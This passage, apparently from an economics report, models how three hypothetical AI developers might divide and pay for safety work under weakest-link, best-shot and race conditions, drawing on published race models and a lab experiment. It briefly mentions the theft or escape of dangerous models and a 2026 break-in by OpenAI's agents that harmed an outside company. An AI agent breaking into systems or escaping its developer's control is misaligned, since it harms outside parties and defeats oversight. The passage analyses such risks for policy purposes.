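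Chichilnisky and Hammond describe an allocation that no country has reason to refuse. Each country receives enough permits to cover what it would have emitted without trade, and can then trade them. It can always keep its permits and emit that amount, so it trades only if it gains. They prove that every country ends up with at least as much to consume, and with more unless the permits were already held where they were worth most.

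The same method works for the three developers if the organiser starts from the efforts in the table. The price settles at about 9.96. Small does 2.49 units instead of 2.21 and sells the difference, which leaves it 0.15 better off. Large gains 0.02 and Medium gains 0.01. The developers trade only 0.28 units, compared with 4.17 under equal obligations, so a seller able to raise its price could do much less damage.

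Chichilnisky and Hammond hold total emissions fixed, so their proof does not show whether the total is the right one. Their model also has only one consumer good, and they warn that with many goods, trade in permits can change other prices enough to cancel some countries' gains. For AI developers, the harder problem may be setting each developer's initial obligation. If a regulator based it on the safety work a developer was already doing, developers that expected the scheme would have a reason to do less before it began.

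## When safety depends on the weakest or the best developer

The calculations so far have added the developers' efforts together. A unit of work removed a unit of risk whichever developer did it, so the work could go wherever it cost least. But if all three developers hold equally dangerous models, a thief needs to steal only one, and extra security at Large does not make up for weak security at Small.

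### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

*System Reliability and Free Riding*, by the economist Varian, uses city walls to explain three cases that go back to a 1983 article by Jack Hirshleifer. Under total effort, protection is the sum of what everyone does, as when a wall's strength depends on how much stone the builders lay between them. Under weakest link, protection equals the smallest contribution (Hirshleifer 1985, *From weakest-link to best-shot*), as when the enemy attacks wherever the wall is lowest. Under best shot, it equals the largest contribution, as when a city has several separate walls and only the highest one matters.

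Scott Barrett, another economist, applied these cases to public goods that benefit every country. In his table, reproduced in *Friendly AI as a global public good* (Wulfsohn, 2016), slowing climate change depends on total effort, defence against asteroids on the single best effort, and eradicating a disease on the weakest. A review of Barrett's book, *Why Cooperate?*, notes that the world can limit climate change without Monaco and Montenegro, but a weakest-link good needs every country. The eradication of smallpox, for example, may have been possible only because of a break in Sudan's long civil war, according to the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006).

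### Matching the cases to AI safety work

A published alignment method comes close to a best-shot good. Once one developer has released a good method, the others can use it, and a second-best method adds little. Wulfsohn puts the technical problems of controlling a superintelligent AI in this category, and Blomquist and colleagues suggest that it also includes breakthroughs in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system behaves as specified. The fit is imperfect because nobody knows beforehand which attempt will succeed. If two teams each have an independent 50 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 75 percent, so the second team still helps. A method also makes a model safer only if the model's developer applies it, so adoption may remain a weakest-link problem after the method is discovered.

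Preventing the theft or escape of a dangerous model is closer to a weakest-link problem. One escaped model can do harm however well the other developers guard theirs. Thieves also choose their targets. *Interdependent Security* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2004) points out that when one house advertises its alarm, burglars are likely to turn to others. If one developer published an equally dangerous model, guarding the others would achieve very little.

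Still, Large's model is probably more capable than Small's, so a thief would rather have it, and guarding it well is worth something even if Small is careless. Economists call this in-between case a "weaker link". *Introductions of Invasive Species* (Burnett, 2006) applies the term to keeping out foreign plants and animals, where effort above the lowest level still helps, but less and less.

Total effort fits work that developers pool. Blomquist and colleagues give the example of developing standards for safety assessment together.

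### The three developers under weakest link

Suppose protection equals the lowest of the three efforts, and each unit of it is still worth 6 to Large, 3 to Medium and 1 to Small. Effort above the lowest adds no protection, so at the joint optimum all three make the same effort, x. Raising x by one unit costs them x + 2x + 4x = 7x in total and is worth 10 to them together. The best common effort is therefore where 7x = 10, which gives x = 10/7, or about 1.43.

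Marginal cost is then 1.43 at Large, 2.86 at Medium and 5.71 at Small. These add up to 10, whereas each had to equal 10 when safety depended on total effort.

The equal-marginal-cost rule fails here because it assumes a unit of work is worth the same whoever does it. The three developers are doing 4.29 units in total. Under the rule, Large would do 2.45 of them, Medium 1.22 and Small 0.61. That would cut the total cost from 7.14 to 5.25, but it would also cut protection from 1.43 to 0.61. The combined payoff would fall from 7.14 to 0.87, which is less than the developers would get with no agreement.

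If each developer decides alone, Large will go up to 6 units as long as the others match it, Medium up to 1.5, and Small up to 0.25, so protection can't exceed 0.25. It could be lower, because a developer that expects the others to do nothing has no reason to do anything. Every common level from 0 to 0.25 is a Nash equilibrium. Varian shows that if developers take turns and can see earlier choices, they reach 0.25, because the first to choose knows that the others will match it up to their own limits.

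### Paying the least safe developer

At the joint optimum, Small spends 4.08 on protection that is worth 1.43 to it. Small would get 0.125 by going alone, so it needs at least 2.78 from the others to agree. The others can easily pay this, because Large spends 1.02 and gains 8.57.

One way for Large and Medium to pay is to cover part of Small's costs. If they covered 82.5 percent, a subsidy of 3.37, Small would choose to do 1.43 units. If Large, Medium and Small split the total cost of their safety work 60, 30 and 10 percent, Large would provide 3.27 of the subsidy, more than three times what it spends on its own work, and all three would be better off than if each acted alone. Large could not replace the subsidy with more safety work of its own, because if it did 6 units, as it does when acting alone under total effort, it would spend 18 and protection would stay at 1.43.

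Being able to pay each other therefore matters far more under weakest link. Without payments, the three developers lose all of their gain from cooperating, compared with only 0.6 percent under total effort. Small's best choice for itself is 0.25 units, so it would refuse to do more without payment. Large and Medium cannot compensate it by doing extra work themselves, because that work would protect nobody.

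Only Small needs a subsidy here, because Medium and Large would each choose at least 1.43 units if the others matched them. If we also count the 90 per unit the public gains, all three should choose 14.3 units. None of them would choose that much, so the government would have to pay or compel all three.

A subsidy for the least safe developer rewards weakness, and a developer that expects the money may let its safeguards slip to get more. Varian considers a negligence rule as an alternative, under which a court sets a standard of care and anyone who falls short pays for the harm to the others. With a standard of 1.43 units, Small would comply, since a slight shortfall would cost it 10 per unit, including 9 in compensation, and save it at most 5.71. But Small would then bear the whole loss of 2.65 itself, which may seem fair to someone who thinks developers should pay for the risks they create.

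Strict liability, which makes a party pay whether or not it was careless, generally does not work when safety depends on the weakest developer. Protection then requires every developer to take care, but each has less reason to do so if it knows the others will compensate it for any failure.

Reducing the number of developers that must guard a dangerous model may be cheaper still. Suppose Small stopped keeping such a model on its own computers and rented access to Large's. Only Large and Medium would then have to guard one, their best common effort would rise to 3.33, and the combined payoff would rise from 7.14 to 16.7. Large and Medium could pay Small to make the change if it cost Small less than about 9.5 in lost business. Varian similarly finds that as more members with differing costs join a system, it becomes more reliable under total effort and less reliable under weakest link.

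### The three developers under best shot

If only the best effort counts, Large should do all the safety work because it removes risk most cheaply. It should continue until its marginal cost reaches 10, which happens at 10 units. If Medium also did 5 units, it would spend 25 on a method that nobody used.

Without a deal, Large stops at 6 units and the others do nothing. Going from 6 to 10 would cost Large another 32 and bring it only 24 in benefits, so the two smaller developers, Medium and Small, would have to pay it at least 8. They would gain 16 from the extra work, so a deal could leave all three better off.

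| | Total effort | Weakest link | Best shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection if each decides alone | 7.75 | at most 0.25 | 6 |
| Protection at the joint optimum | 17.5 | 1.43 | 10 |
| Efforts at the joint optimum (Large, Medium, Small) | 10, 5, 2.5 | 1.43 each | 10, 0, 0 |
| Combined payoff if each decides alone | 57.1 | at most 2.28 | 42 |
| Combined payoff at the joint optimum | 87.5 | 7.14 | 50 |
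| Who receives money | Small | Small | Large |

In the table, developers who decide alone reach 60 percent of the best level of protection under best shot and at most 17.5 percent under weakest link. Economists usually expect weakest link to do better. Varian proves that if everyone has the same costs and benefits, weakest link leads to no shortfall, provided they settle on the best equilibrium. Each member's best choice is then also best for the group, because a member who pays for one unit also benefits from everyone else's matching unit.

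The running example differs because its developers are so unequal. Barrett argues in the task force's volume that differences between countries make public goods easier to supply. This is true when safety depends on the best developer (best shot), because a developer with a lot at stake will do most of the work alone. But the running example is a weakest-link case, and its problem comes entirely from the inequality between developers.

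Even similar developers may provide too little safety if they do not know each other's costs. Barbieri and Malueg show in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* that even the best equilibrium is then inefficient when the smallest contribution determines the level of the public good.

### When each developer adds its own risk

Many AI accidents probably fit none of these cases exactly. Suppose each developer has its own chance of causing a catastrophe, independent of the others'. If the chances are p_L, p_M and p_S, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is

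1 − (1 − p_L)(1 − p_M)(1 − p_S).

If each of the three developers has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 2.97 percent. This is close to the sum of the individual risks, so the arithmetic in the earlier sections is a good approximation. If each has a 50 percent chance, the total risk is 87.5 percent. Cutting one developer's risk by 10 percentage points then lowers the total by only 2.5 points, because one of the others would probably have caused a catastrophe anyway.

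The equal-marginal-cost rule needs only an adjustment here. Removing a percentage point of risk at one developer helps only if all the others avoid catastrophe. Suppose Large's risk is 10 percent and Small's is 50 percent. Large then has a 90 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, and Small has a 50 percent chance. Medium's risk affects the value of work at both equally. A point removed at Small is therefore worth 1.8 times as much as one removed at Large, so work at Small should continue until the last point there costs 1.8 times as much as at Large. If the risks were 1 and 3 percent, the difference would be only 2 percent, which is too small to matter.

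### Why carelessness spreads

A developer therefore has less reason to protect itself when others are unprotected. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, worked this out for airlines, most of which screened only the bags they checked in themselves. In 1988 terrorists checked in a bag containing a bomb in Malta. Nobody inspected the bag when it changed planes in Frankfurt and London, and the bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie.

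In the paper's two-airline example, a bomb would cost an airline 1,000, and screening costs 185. An airline that does not screen has a 20 percent chance of loading a bomb that explodes on its own plane and a 10 percent chance of passing one to the other airline. If the other airline screens, screening prevents an expected loss of 200, so it is worth the 185. If the other doesn't, screening is worth only 180, because a bomb transferred from the other airline would destroy the plane anyway in a tenth of cases. Each airline therefore screens only if the other does. There are two Nash equilibria: both airlines screen and pay 185 each, or neither screens and each expects to lose 280.

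The incentive weakens further when one failure can hurt everyone. A bomb destroys one plane, but a virus on one computer can infect a whole network. With the same numbers, protecting a computer is worth 200 × 0.9^k when k others are unprotected, which is 180 when k is 1, about 70 when k is 10 and about 8 when k is 30. An AI accident would resemble the virus more than the bomb if it led governments to shut down the whole industry.

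This also means that changing one company's behaviour can change everyone's. Heal and Kunreuther's 2004 paper gives an example of three airlines that at first don't screen for bombs. Screening costs the first two 85 each and is worth only 63 to each, largely because the third airline is so likely to pass them a bomb. Screening costs the third 200 and is worth 162 to it. If someone pays the third airline 38 to start screening, screening becomes worth at least 90 to each of the others, so they start too. The first two could pay the 38 themselves. Each would then face a cost of 85 plus its share of the payment, instead of an expected loss of 433.

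Heal and Kunreuther say that a group "tips" the rest when its investment in safety leads the others to invest too. They prove that, under certain symmetry assumptions, the smallest group that can do this is made up of the members that put the others at most risk, and that this group is also the cheapest to pay. Applied to AI developers, this means the money should go first to the developer that most endangers the others, which might be a large company with many users.

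Tipping can happen only if a protected member remains exposed to the others' failures. If protection is complete, as with a perfect vaccine, each person needs it less once others have it. The same paper finds no tipping in research whose results spill over to rivals, because a company that can use someone else's discovery has less reason to look for its own. So a leading developer might encourage others to improve their security by improving its own, but publishing its safety research might discourage them from doing theirs. In the weakest-link example, Small would stop at 0.25 whatever Large did, so setting an example would not be enough.

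### Which case describes AI

Very little direct evidence shows whether safety depends on the weakest or the best developer. The classifications by Wulfsohn and by Blomquist and colleagues are suggestions based on reasoning rather than data, and Wulfsohn was writing about a future in which governments lead AI development. Nobody appears to have estimated how the risks from real developers combine.

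Laboratory experiments support the general theory. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had participants choose in turn and found, as predicted, the least free riding under weakest link and the most under best shot. But this shows how people behave once they know which case they are in, which an AI developer would first have to find out.

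The 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents shows that one developer's failure can harm an outside company no matter how careful other developers are. That is consistent with a weakest-link model, in which safety depends only on the least safe developer, but also with a model in which each developer adds its own independent risk. Safety work at the second-worst developer helps only in the second model, and there are no records of rare catastrophes that would show whether it does.

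*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models a government that can make computing cheaper for one of several competing AI developers. Subsidising a developer that is much more safety-conscious than the rest can be the safest choice, depending on how the developers' risks combine. Subsidising one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious can often do harm. If safety-consciousness means how bad a developer thinks a disaster would be, it is often better to subsidise the less concerned developer, because the more concerned one will not sacrifice as much safety to compete. Developers can also use subsidised computing to make their models more powerful, so the result does not apply directly to payments for safety work.

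If the three developers treated a weakest-link problem as one of total effort and did 10, 5 and 2.5 units of work, they would spend 87.5 on protection worth 25. Which case applies probably depends on the type of work, so a regulator could reasonably treat each type separately, paying the most capable developers for research that everyone can use and helping the least secure ones guard their models. For ordinary accident prevention, the equal-marginal-cost rule remains a fairly good guide as long as each developer's risk is small.

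## How competition changes the effect of a safety burden

The analysis so far has included only the direct cost of safety work to the developer that does it. In a race, a developer that does more safety work also falls behind, because the staff and chips it uses for safety can't help build the next model, and customers may go to whoever releases first. A burden on one developer therefore helps its rivals both by making the industry safer and by slowing a competitor. The rivals may also change their own plans in response.

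### The three developers in a race

Suppose each unit of safety effort slows a developer enough to reduce its expected winnings from leading the market by 2, and its two rivals gain 1 each. Large now gets 6 − 2 = 4 from a unit of effort, so it stops at 4 units instead of 6. Medium stops at 0.5. Small does nothing, because it would gain 1 from a unit of effort but lose 2 in expected winnings. Total effort falls from 7.75 units to 4.5.

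The joint optimum stays at 17.5 units because whatever one developer loses in the race, the others gain. The race therefore raises the combined gain from cooperation, from 30.4 to 50.75.

| Developer | Effort alone, no race | Effort alone, race | Payoff alone, race | Payoff at joint optimum, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 6 | 4 | 11.5 | 42.5 |
| Medium | 1.5 | 0.5 | 16.25 | 30 |
| Small | 0.25 | 0 | 9 | 15 |

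The last column assumes that each developer pays for its own work. Small refused that arrangement when there was no race, but it would accept it in a race because the 15 units of work by Large and Medium slow them down and let Small catch up.

A burden on Large alone is much harder for Large to bear. If a regulator required 10 units from Large and none from the other two, Large would lose 8 without a race and 18 with one.

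In this made-up example, removing a unit of risk slows every developer equally. Rivals also don't react to each other, since each developer's best effort is the same whatever the others do. Economists have built fuller models of AI races to study those reactions.

### The first model of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, sets out the model that most later work starts from. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first, and the probability that its AI is safe equals the safety level it chose.

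Each team can improve its chance of winning by accepting a greater chance of disaster. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* summarises the result, it can be rational for every team to cut its own safety investment to win, even though disaster would leave no winner. More teams or greater hostility between them can increase the danger. In this model, the danger also increases when teams know more about each other's skill. A team chooses its safety level only once, so it can't use what it learns to reward a rival's restraint.

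### Two reasons to go too fast

A developer in a race has two reasons to go faster than is best for the industry as a whole. It hopes to take the prize from its rivals, and it ignores the harm that its speed does to them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the two. It reuses the scenario from Gan's work on compute, in which a developer at full speed is 18 months from AI that outperforms the best human experts. In this version, three identical developers each choose what share of their compute to put into capability research, and a catastrophe at any of them wipes out the future profits of all three.

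Arriving first helps a developer win the prize but doesn't guarantee it. A developer a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with one in three if all three are level. The prize is half the value at stake, and the developers keep the other half whoever wins.

A developer that arrives a month earlier gains 0.25 percent because it values earlier profits more than later ones, and another 2.5 percent because it is more likely to win. It weighs this 2.75 percent gain against the added risk of catastrophe, but counts only a third of the harm because all three developers bear the risk equally. It will therefore slow down by a month only if the delay lowers the hazard (the sum of the monthly risks of catastrophe) by at least three times 2.75, or about 8.3, percentage points.

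In general, each developer requires a month of delay to remove at least

N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π

of hazard. N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate (0.25 percent), κ measures how far a month's lead improves the odds of winning (0.075), and π is the prize's share of the total value (one half). If a common rule set one speed for everyone, the threshold would be only r. No developer could gain on the others, and whoever chose the speed would count the harm to all three.

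| What developers take into account | Hazard a month's delay must remove | Compute for capability research | Months to finish | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing, as above | 8.3% | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| The prize, and all the harm from their own speed | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| A third of the harm, with no reward for speed | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule for all three | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

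The 37-month figure comes from putting the 3.1 percent research share into Gan's formula for arrival dates. Such small research shares are still enough for arrival because compute doubles every six months in the scenario. Halving the research share from 50 to 25 percent delays arrival by only four months, from 18 to 22.

The share of the problem caused by the reward for speed depends on which cause we remove first. If we remove the reward first, the probability of catastrophe falls by 63 percentage points, about 91 percent of the 69 points that a common rule would remove. If we first make developers count all the harm, removing the reward afterwards accounts for only 39 percent. Gan's average over the two orders is 65 percent. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other, since a developer that counts a third of the harm gives three times as much weight to every gain from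 speed.

Like the joint optimum, the common rule does not take the public into account. Governments may also be unlikely to keep AI research nearly at a standstill for almost six years. If the rule could delay arrival by at most 12 months, developers would use 7.7 percent of their compute for capability research, and the probability of catastrophe would be 47 percent.

### A safety burden on every developer

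At first, each of the three developers in the scenario puts 5 percent of its compute into safety research. Gan then requires a larger share from all of them and lets them choose their speed again.

| Required safety share | Capability research when racing | Catastrophe probability when racing | Catastrophe probability under a common rule on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
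| 25% | 75.0% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Raising the safety share fivefold thus leaves racing developers with a 53.6 percent chance of catastrophe, partly because they race faster. Once safety research has made each stage less dangerous, a month of delay reduces the danger by less, so developers have less reason to wait. If they had kept capability research at 50 percent, the probability would have fallen to about 46 percent, according to Gan's equations. The faster race cancels roughly a quarter of the benefit.

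Most of the difference between 53.6 and 4.1 percent arises because the common rule slows research almost to a stop, which gives safety knowledge years to build up. This slowdown would bring the probability down to 5.8 percent even with the original safety share. In this model, a rule about speed lowers the probability far more than a rule about safety spending.

But the model probably exaggerates how much developers would speed up. Its developers use 25 percent of their compute for safety and 75 percent for capability research, which leaves none for serving customers. They accept this because their payoff doesn't include revenue from customers before the finish. A real developer would need that revenue to pay for its chips, so it would have to take some of the extra safety compute from research.

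Gan applies the result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. The accord doesn't limit speed, so in the model each developer still gains as much as before by going faster. Audits could lower the risk by increasing safety work or making it more productive. If safety research became a quarter more productive, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent if developers kept the same speed, but only to 66 percent once they sped up. Gan doesn't model the audits, so the argument is about what the accord leaves out, not whether its controls work.

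### Restraint by one developer

A burden on a single developer has a much smaller effect. Gan fixes one developer's research share at a low level and lets the other two respond. The table's last column is calculated from the paper's formula for the contest.

| Restrained developer's research share | Rivals' research share | Catastrophe probability | Catastrophe probability if all three did the same | Restrained developer's chance of winning |
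|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 19% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 15% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 1% |

In every case, the industry gets less than a third of the risk reduction it would get if all three developers slowed down. In the last case, the restrained developer's expected payoff falls by about a fifth, while each rival's more than doubles. The rivals gain because they are more likely to survive and have one fewer serious competitor. They are free riding, as in the earlier sections, but here the restrained developer also loses its place in the market to them.

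The rivals in the table slow down a little, but in other cases they might speed up. When one developer drops back, the others become more likely to win, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe, which gives them a reason to slow down. But a little extra speed also raises their chance of winning by more than before, which gives them a reason to speed up. With three developers, the first effect is stronger if the prize is worth more than three times what each developer keeps without winning, and the second is stronger if it is worth less. In Gan's baseline the prize is worth exactly three times that amount, so a slight slowdown by one developer leaves the others' speed unchanged. With only two developers, the rival always responds to a slight slowdown by slowing too.

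These results show that burdening one of the three developers alone is a weak way to reduce the total risk. Because the developers are identical, the results can't show whether Large, Medium or Small should bear a burden.

### What moves Gan's numbers

The 18 months and the 75 percent are again the AI Futures Project's uncertain estimates. Gan also assumed that racing developers put half their compute into capability research, and set κ to the value that would make them do so. The model therefore assumes rather than predicts how fast developers race. It then calculates what they would do under other rules, if they race for the reasons the model assumes.

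The value of a lead strongly affects how fast developers race and how likely a catastrophe is. If a lead were half as valuable, racing developers would put 8 percent of their compute into capability research and finish in about 29 months, with a 49 percent probability of catastrophe. If it were twice as valuable, they would put all their compute except the safety share into capability research and finish in under 15 months, with an 81 percent probability of catastrophe.

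Gan also tries a starting probability of 25 percent. The common rule then lowers it to 3.8 percent, and the prize accounts for 44 percent of the gap on average, so the ignored harm becomes the larger cause. Below a starting probability of about 12 percent, no value of κ makes developers choose the assumed speed. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates don't assume a full-speed race, so they should be lower than the model's starting probability, which does.

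The benefit of delay depends on safety research making progress during it. If researchers learned nothing during a slowdown, it would only prolong exposure to dangerous models, and even a common rule would require developers to hurry. If the full-speed period were 36 months instead of 18, the common rule would stretch it to 84 months and the probability would fall to 4 percent. The common rule is much safer than the race in all the cases Gan reports, but the percentages are not forecasts.

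### More developers

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that having more firms in an AI race can be dangerous, even though competition regulators usually want more firms in a market. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across a wide range of mental tasks. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry spends more of them on speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster when it comes.

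Gan reaches a similar result in a different model, where each new developer brings its own compute. Two racing developers put 11 percent of their compute into capability research and run a 53 percent risk. With four or five developers, each uses as much compute for research as it can, and the risk is 81 percent. These figures assume that the danger at a given speed does not depend on the number of developers. If each additional developer added its own danger, developers might race less hard, but the total risk would still rise in all of Gan's calculations, which cover up to five developers.

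Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical number of firms. With fewer firms than this, a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI, but with more, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

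*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) extends this reasoning to conclude that the shared catastrophe does not affect each racer's decision. That holds if the catastrophe is equally likely whoever wins the race. If a developer can lower the total risk by slowing down, as in Gan's model, the danger still gives it some reason to do so. The strength of that reason depends on how much of the risk comes from the developer's own work, which nobody has measured for real developers.

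The effect of a financial burden also depends on the critical number of firms. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes disaster more or less likely changes at that number. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources can make AI safer when there are few firms, because developers spend part of these resources on safety. A safety levy that took money from a few developers could therefore increase the risk, unless the money went back into safety work. The same levy might reduce the risk in a crowded market.

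Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic than Gan about restraint by one firm. In their model, when one firm credibly commits to going slower, its competitors slow down too, and every firm can end up better off. A sincere announcement isn't enough, because the firm would still be tempted to speed up later. This also suggests why some AI executives ask for regulation while spending billions on development. A common rule would let them be more careful without losing ground to each other.

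### When the leader slows down

In Gan's model, developers choose one speed and keep it. Real companies can watch each other and change their plans, which may make restraint easier. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, g, which is slower than a firm at full speed. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible only once the more advanced firm goes beyond what that knowledge can handle, and it may become more likely as the firm gets further ahead of safety knowledge.

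Each firm's profit rises with its own capability at rate α and falls with its rival's capability at a lower rate, β. The firms may settle into racing, where both always go at full speed, or into what the paper calls pacing. In pacing, the leader slows down or stops, the follower goes at full speed until it catches up, and then both advance only as fast as safety knowledge. But if safety is too far behind at the start, the leader keeps racing even under the pacing strategy.

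Suppose the hazard is a constant λ whenever capability is ahead of safety. When both firms race, they face this hazard, but their profits grow faster than under pacing by (1 − g)(α − β). If λ is smaller than this extra growth, both firms do better by racing and pacing can't last. If λ is larger, both prefer pacing. But if a firm's rival will race whatever happens, slowing down would avoid λ but reduce the firm's own profit growth by (1 − g)α, so the firm keeps racing unless λ is larger than (1 − g)α.

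For example, with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1.

| Hazard | What firms may do |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Race |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 1 | Pace, while permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium |

For a hazard that grows with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an average that gives the same payoff from racing, and the limits stay the same. In their example this average is 0.9, so either outcome is possible. The leader starts level with safety knowledge and slightly ahead of the follower. If the leader races, its expected payoff is 0.345 times its current profit rate. If it slows down and the follower races on after catching up, the multiple is 0.340. If both pace after the follower catches up, the multiple is about 0.370, calculated from their equations.

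The leader should therefore slow down if it expects the follower to stop racing once they are level. The leader gives up its whole lead before the follower sacrifices anything, and the follower gains far more, about 36 percent compared with 7 percent for the leader. As in Olson's account of the large and small members of a group, the leader bears a disproportionate share of the burden and still benefits.

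This gives some support to putting the first burden on the leader, since only the most advanced model creates danger in this setting and slowing the follower would remove no risk. But the leader here is the firm with the most capable model, which may not be the largest firm. The burden is also lost growth rather than spending on safety, because safety knowledge advances in this setting without anyone paying for it. And the argument depends on the follower adding no risk as it races to catch up, which would be false if a thief could steal its model or if each developer adds its own chance of an accident.

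The leader must also be able to see what the follower is doing. If firms keep new models secret for a while before release, one can speed up unnoticed and build a lead that remains after the other finds out. For hazards between the two limits, pacing typically lasts only if this delay is short enough, so outside evaluators who report on unreleased models could help sustain it. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, more information increased the danger. The difference is that firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to what they learn.

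A leader might instead pay a follower to stop, or share technology with it. *IAEA Solution* (2022), a draft paper on races for dangerous technologies, finds that leaders sometimes share discoveries to discourage followers from racing. Sharing can work even when nobody can verify compliance, and in some cases where payment would not. Much depends on the size of the leader's advantage. If the finding applies to AI developers, the leader could bear some of the cost of safety by giving away knowledge instead of money.

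### A laboratory race

These models assume that companies calculate their interests correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave. They recruited participants online, matched them in pairs and told each to act as a company developing a technology. The main analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions.

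In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also paid more in that round, 2.4 instead of 1 if the other player chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the other chose Unsafe. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100, or the two split it if they were level.

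A winner who had played Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The loser faced no such risk and kept the earnings from each round.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered a prediction that people would play Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but they found no significant difference. People's general willingness to take risks, measured separately, didn't predict their choices either.

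The rules may partly explain the first result. If both players chose Safe for nine rounds, each would get 59. If one player chose Unsafe just once while the other stayed safe, the first would win the whole prize and could expect about 103 with a maximum risk of 60 percent, or 99 with a maximum of 90 percent. This made a single unsafe move very tempting at either risk level.

The other player's last move affected a player's choice more than being one step further behind did. If two players were level and one had last played Safe, that player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high when the other had last played Unsafe as when the other had last played Safe. That would raise a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65 percent. If both had last played Safe, being one step further behind would raise a 50 percent chance to about 57 percent.

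The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect was barely significant (p = 0.048) and was not significant when the analysis left out players' first moves. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimate was in the opposite direction, with those further ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their registered predictions had failed, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect.

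The experiment's results apply only partly to AI developers. Participants played for about nine rounds and had no customers, staff or regulators to answer to. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI accident can hurt others. The results make it plausible that one competitor's carelessness makes others more careless, which fits the models in which firms respond to each other, but we can infer little about companies from the size of the effect.

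There were also only two players. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) had language models play a version with up to five. Patterns of play differed from model to model, and group size had no consistent effect. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the race, so their choices are a poor guide to what people would do.

Neither study imposed a safety burden on a player. A more direct test would be to put three people in a race, require one to play Safe, and see whether the other two slow down or take advantage.

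## Whether larger developers should carry more of the cost

The claim that larger developers should carry more of the cost of safety can mean that they should do more of the work or pay more of the bill. Dividing the work is a question of efficiency, because a bad division wastes money. Who pays is mostly a question of fairness and what developers would accept, since money can be transferred between developers without changing the work.

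Whether Large should carry more also depends on the point of comparison. When each developer decides alone, Large does 77 percent of the work and bears 88 percent of the cost. At the joint optimum, it does 57 percent of the work and bears 57 percent of the cost. Its effort rises from 6 units to 10, but the others' efforts rise more. A regulator starting from the go-alone levels should therefore ask Large for more work and expect its share of the total to fall.

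### Size as a guide to who does the work

A size rule divides the work in proportion to what each developer has at stake, which is 6:3:1 in the running example. To remove 17.5 units of risk, Large would remove 10.5, Medium 5.25 and Small 1.75. The total cost would be 88.8, slightly more than the minimum of 87.5. If each developer paid for its own work, their payoffs would be 49.9, 24.9 and 11.4. All three would do better than they would alone, so Small would agree without any transfer.

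The rule does well because Large also removes risk most cheaply. If we reverse the cost parameters, to 4 for Large, 2 for Medium and 1 for Small, dividing the work in the same ratio costs 249.6. The cheapest division would still cost 87.5, but Small would do 10 units and Large 2.5.

The result also depends on how we measure size. The table includes the made-up shares of revenue (80, 15 and 5 percent) and of risk created (50, 30 and 20 percent) from the discussion of who should pay. Each entry is the cost of removing 17.5 units.

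| Division of the work | Large is cheapest (1, 2, 4) | Equal costs (2, 2, 2) | Small is cheapest (4, 2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest possible | 87.5 | 102.1 | 87.5 |
| By stake, 6:3:1 | 88.8 | 140.9 | 249.6 |
| By revenue, 80:15:5 | 106.4 | 203.7 | 399.3 |
| By risk created, 50:30:20 | 90.3 | 116.4 | 186.8 |
| Equal split | 119.1 | 102.1 | 119.1 |

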